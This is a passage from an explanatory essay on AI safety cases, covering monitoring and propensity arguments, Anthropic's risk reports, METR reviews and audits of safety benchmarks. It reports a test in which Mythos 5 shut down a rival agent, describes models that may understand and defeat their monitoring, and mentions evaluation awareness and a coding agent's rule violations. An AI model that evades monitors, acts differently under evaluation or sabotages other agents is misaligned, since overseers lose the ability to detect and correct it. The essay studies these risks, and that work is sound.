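- **A monitor would stop it.** This requires tests in which a model deliberately tries to evade the monitor. How often the agent would try on its own doesn't matter here.
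- **It does not try.** This requires a failure rate in the operating distribution, so natural data matters most for this argument.

Whether an argument is relevant depends on the setting the safety case covers. If a bank gives the agent permission to change customer records, the second argument may fail even though the model is the same. Balesni and colleagues also want a safety case to cover training, evaluation and the developer's internal use, since unacceptable outcomes can occur before release. They acknowledge that researchers had not confidently established many of the assumptions behind their arguments, and that any numerical probabilities would very likely be miscalibrated.

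Anthropic has since published similar arguments about its own models. *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (Bowman, Wagner and colleagues, 2025) assessed models already in use and concluded that the risk of misaligned actions contributing substantially to a catastrophe was very low but not fully negligible.

Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) divides the argument about misalignment into eight main claims. Some concern what models can do covertly and whether safeguards would prevent harm, as in the earlier proposal, but others concern how models tend to behave. Anthropic claims that severe misalignment across all contexts is very unlikely to exist undetected. For severe misalignment that appears only in some contexts, it claims only that the expected harm is low. The second claim is more cautious because it allows that such misalignment may exist. Anthropic also lists as a limitation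 that context-dependent misalignment may be harder to find and more harmful than it expects.

According to ITmedia's *Mythos 5が「手段を選ばず」「人間を欺き」「競合排除」 AnthropicはフロンティアAIのリスク評価を1段階引き上げ*, Anthropic raised its rating of misalignment risk from "very low" to "low" because of how models behaved in evaluations. In one constructed test, several agents competed in a shared workspace, and Mythos 5 shut down a rival.

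Kumari reports in *Anthropic flags gaps in AI guardrails as models grow more capable* that Anthropic has been making its tests more realistic by seeding scenarios from internal transcripts. The company also plans to keep lines of argument that do not depend on realistic tests, such as monitoring after deployment.

Parallel arguments help most when they fail for different reasons. If tests and monitoring each have a 10% chance of missing a dangerous tendency, and the two chances are independent, both will miss it 1% of the time. But if half of the tests' misses happen because the model understands how people oversee it, and that understanding also defeats the monitoring, both will miss it at least 5% of the time. Kumari reports Anthropic's concern that models may understand their monitoring better than researchers believe, which would reduce confidence in both the monitoring and the tests.

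### Two audits of the benchmarks themselves

A safety case also depends on the quality of its tests. McGregor, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *Risk Management for Mitigating Benchmark Failure Modes*, examined 26 popular language-model benchmarks for ways they could mislead someone making a real decision. They identified 57 failure modes and 196 ways to reduce them, and built BenchRisk, which scores benchmarks on comprehensiveness, intelligibility, consistency, correctness and longevity (how well a benchmark stays reliable over time). All 26 benchmarks had a significant risk in at least one of these areas.

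BenchRisk gives each failure mode a severity from 0 to 1 and an initial likelihood of 1, then multiplies the two to get the risk. For example, letting developers run a benchmark as often as they like has a severity of 0.8. Restricting access reduces the likelihood by 70%, so the remaining risk is 0.24 and the benchmark gets 0.56 points. But restricting access also makes it harder for researchers to compare methods, since they can't download the benchmark.

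The severities and reductions are expert estimates. When five of the researchers separately scored one benchmark, they all agreed on 117 of the 196 mitigations. Many disagreements came from reviewer errors or subjective judgements. A high score is evidence of a benchmark's quality, not of the safety of a model that passes it.

Yu and colleagues reviewed 210 safety benchmarks. Of these, 170 tested only for risks that researchers already understood, and just two tested for entirely unforeseen ones. Only 72 specified which risks they left out. Thirty-six distinguished between levels of severity, and 14 of those gave a principled justification for the levels.

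Yu and his co-authors suggest treating a benchmark's failure rate as a lower bound on the risk in deployment and adding a safety margin, as engineers do. This makes sense for a benchmark that leaves out difficult contexts but not for a stress test made up of them, because the test's failure rate can already be far above the rate in deployment.

The other conversion, which weights failures by how often a subject comes up in real conversations, can also go wrong. For violence and extremism, the published table lists a refusal rate of 80.6% and a prevalence of 0.79%. The formula gives about 150 exposures per 100,000 queries, but the table gives 1,150. For sexual content, the formula gives about 900 and the table 120. The table's results match the formula only if the two prevalences are swapped, so it is unclear which subject accounts for more exposures.

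### Access, selective reporting and ageing tests

Outsiders can rarely check a developer's claims against real use. Business Standard's *As AI scrutiny grows, tech companies strengthen internal safety evaluations* reports that much safety testing still takes place inside the companies that build the models. For a denial test, WildChat is a poor public substitute for the developer's own usage data because it contains so little agentic work.

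The terms of outside reviews also vary. When METR staff reviewed the misalignment section of the August Risk Report, they relied only on Anthropic's internal version of that section. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) says that Anthropic could veto publication or redact any part of the review, though it made no redactions. For METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), published two weeks later, the reviewers had extensive non-public data. Anthropic could still redact non-public information, but METR could disclose whether Anthropic had done so and whether any findings depended significantly on the redacted material.

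Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) proposes that outside evaluators with employee-like access try to verify or falsify specific safety claims. For the coding agent, they could draw their own sample of sessions with denials instead of accepting the developer's. Such access doesn't make evaluators fully independent. NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026) describes potential conflicts of interest and an imbalance of power between evaluators and AI companies.

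Even with limited access, a reviewer can find weaknesses. METR (2026) noted some minor misbehaviour by Claude Opus 4.6 that Anthropic's alignment assessment had not caught, and warned that evaluation awareness might have weakened the results. In a later version of the review, METR (2026) agreed with Anthropic that the risk of catastrophe was very low but not negligible.

Developers also choose which results to publish. Suppose a new model is exactly as safe as the old one, and the developer runs 20 noisy tests. The new model will probably score better on about half of them, and the developer could publish only those without stating anything false. This would be harder if developers committed in advance to a list of tests as well as to pass marks.

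The list has to change over time, though. OpenAI warns that an environment that looks realistic to one generation of models may look artificial to the next, and that evidence that justified confidence in one model may not be enough for its successor. When a developer replaces a test, it can run the old and new models on both versions to avoid mistaking a change in the test for a change in the model.

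### From a failure rate to an acceptable risk

There is no agreed rule for deciding whether a failure in a stress test represents an acceptable risk. Even when a developer sets its own threshold, people can disagree about whether a model has crossed it. In its review of the section on automated research, METR agreed with Anthropic that catastrophic risk from the models it assessed was low, but thought the models might already have crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold.

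In *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, the blogger Zvi made a related complaint about a later model's biological evaluations. He agreed with Anthropic that the model had not crossed the threshold for novel biological threats, but wanted to know what score would have crossed it. Thresholds for propensities would be even harder to set than these capability thresholds, because they would also have to specify the contexts they apply to.

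Yu and colleagues use a benchmark result to estimate the yearly cost of copyright claims against a medium-sized chat service. GPT-4 Turbo, an older OpenAI model, failed 0.6% of the relevant test cases. They multiply this rate by the share of relevant queries (1%), the chance that an infringement leads to a lawsuit (0.2%), the number of queries a year (3.6 million) and the average damages ($31,591), which gives about $14,000 a year. With their high-severity figure of $2.9 million in damages, the estimate would be about $1.25 million. They present the calculation as an illustration, not a prediction. Only the failure rate comes from the benchmark, so testing the model more precisely would do little to reduce the uncertainty in the estimate.

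Potential harm also depends on the number of users. In a trial benchmark on adolescent mental health, GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Sonnet 5 both gave inadequate responses in 12.5% of suicide-attempt scenarios. But the estimated potential harm was about 14 times as high for GPT-5.6 Sol, mainly because of the assumption that far more teenagers use ChatGPT. The estimate does not measure actual injuries. Even so, a failure rate that a developer accepts for a small trial may be too high for a general release.

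At 40 violations per 100,000 sessions, the coding agent would commit 400 violations a day in a service with a million daily sessions. If 1 in 200 caused a serious loss, there would be two such losses a day. Fixing how the agent behaves when the safe route is broken, as in the earlier example, would reduce that to about two every three days if the same share of violations caused serious losses. The developer would still have to decide whether that rate is acceptable, which depends partly on the alternative. If the agent already in use causes three serious losses a day, delaying the repaired version would leave users exposed to the greater risk.
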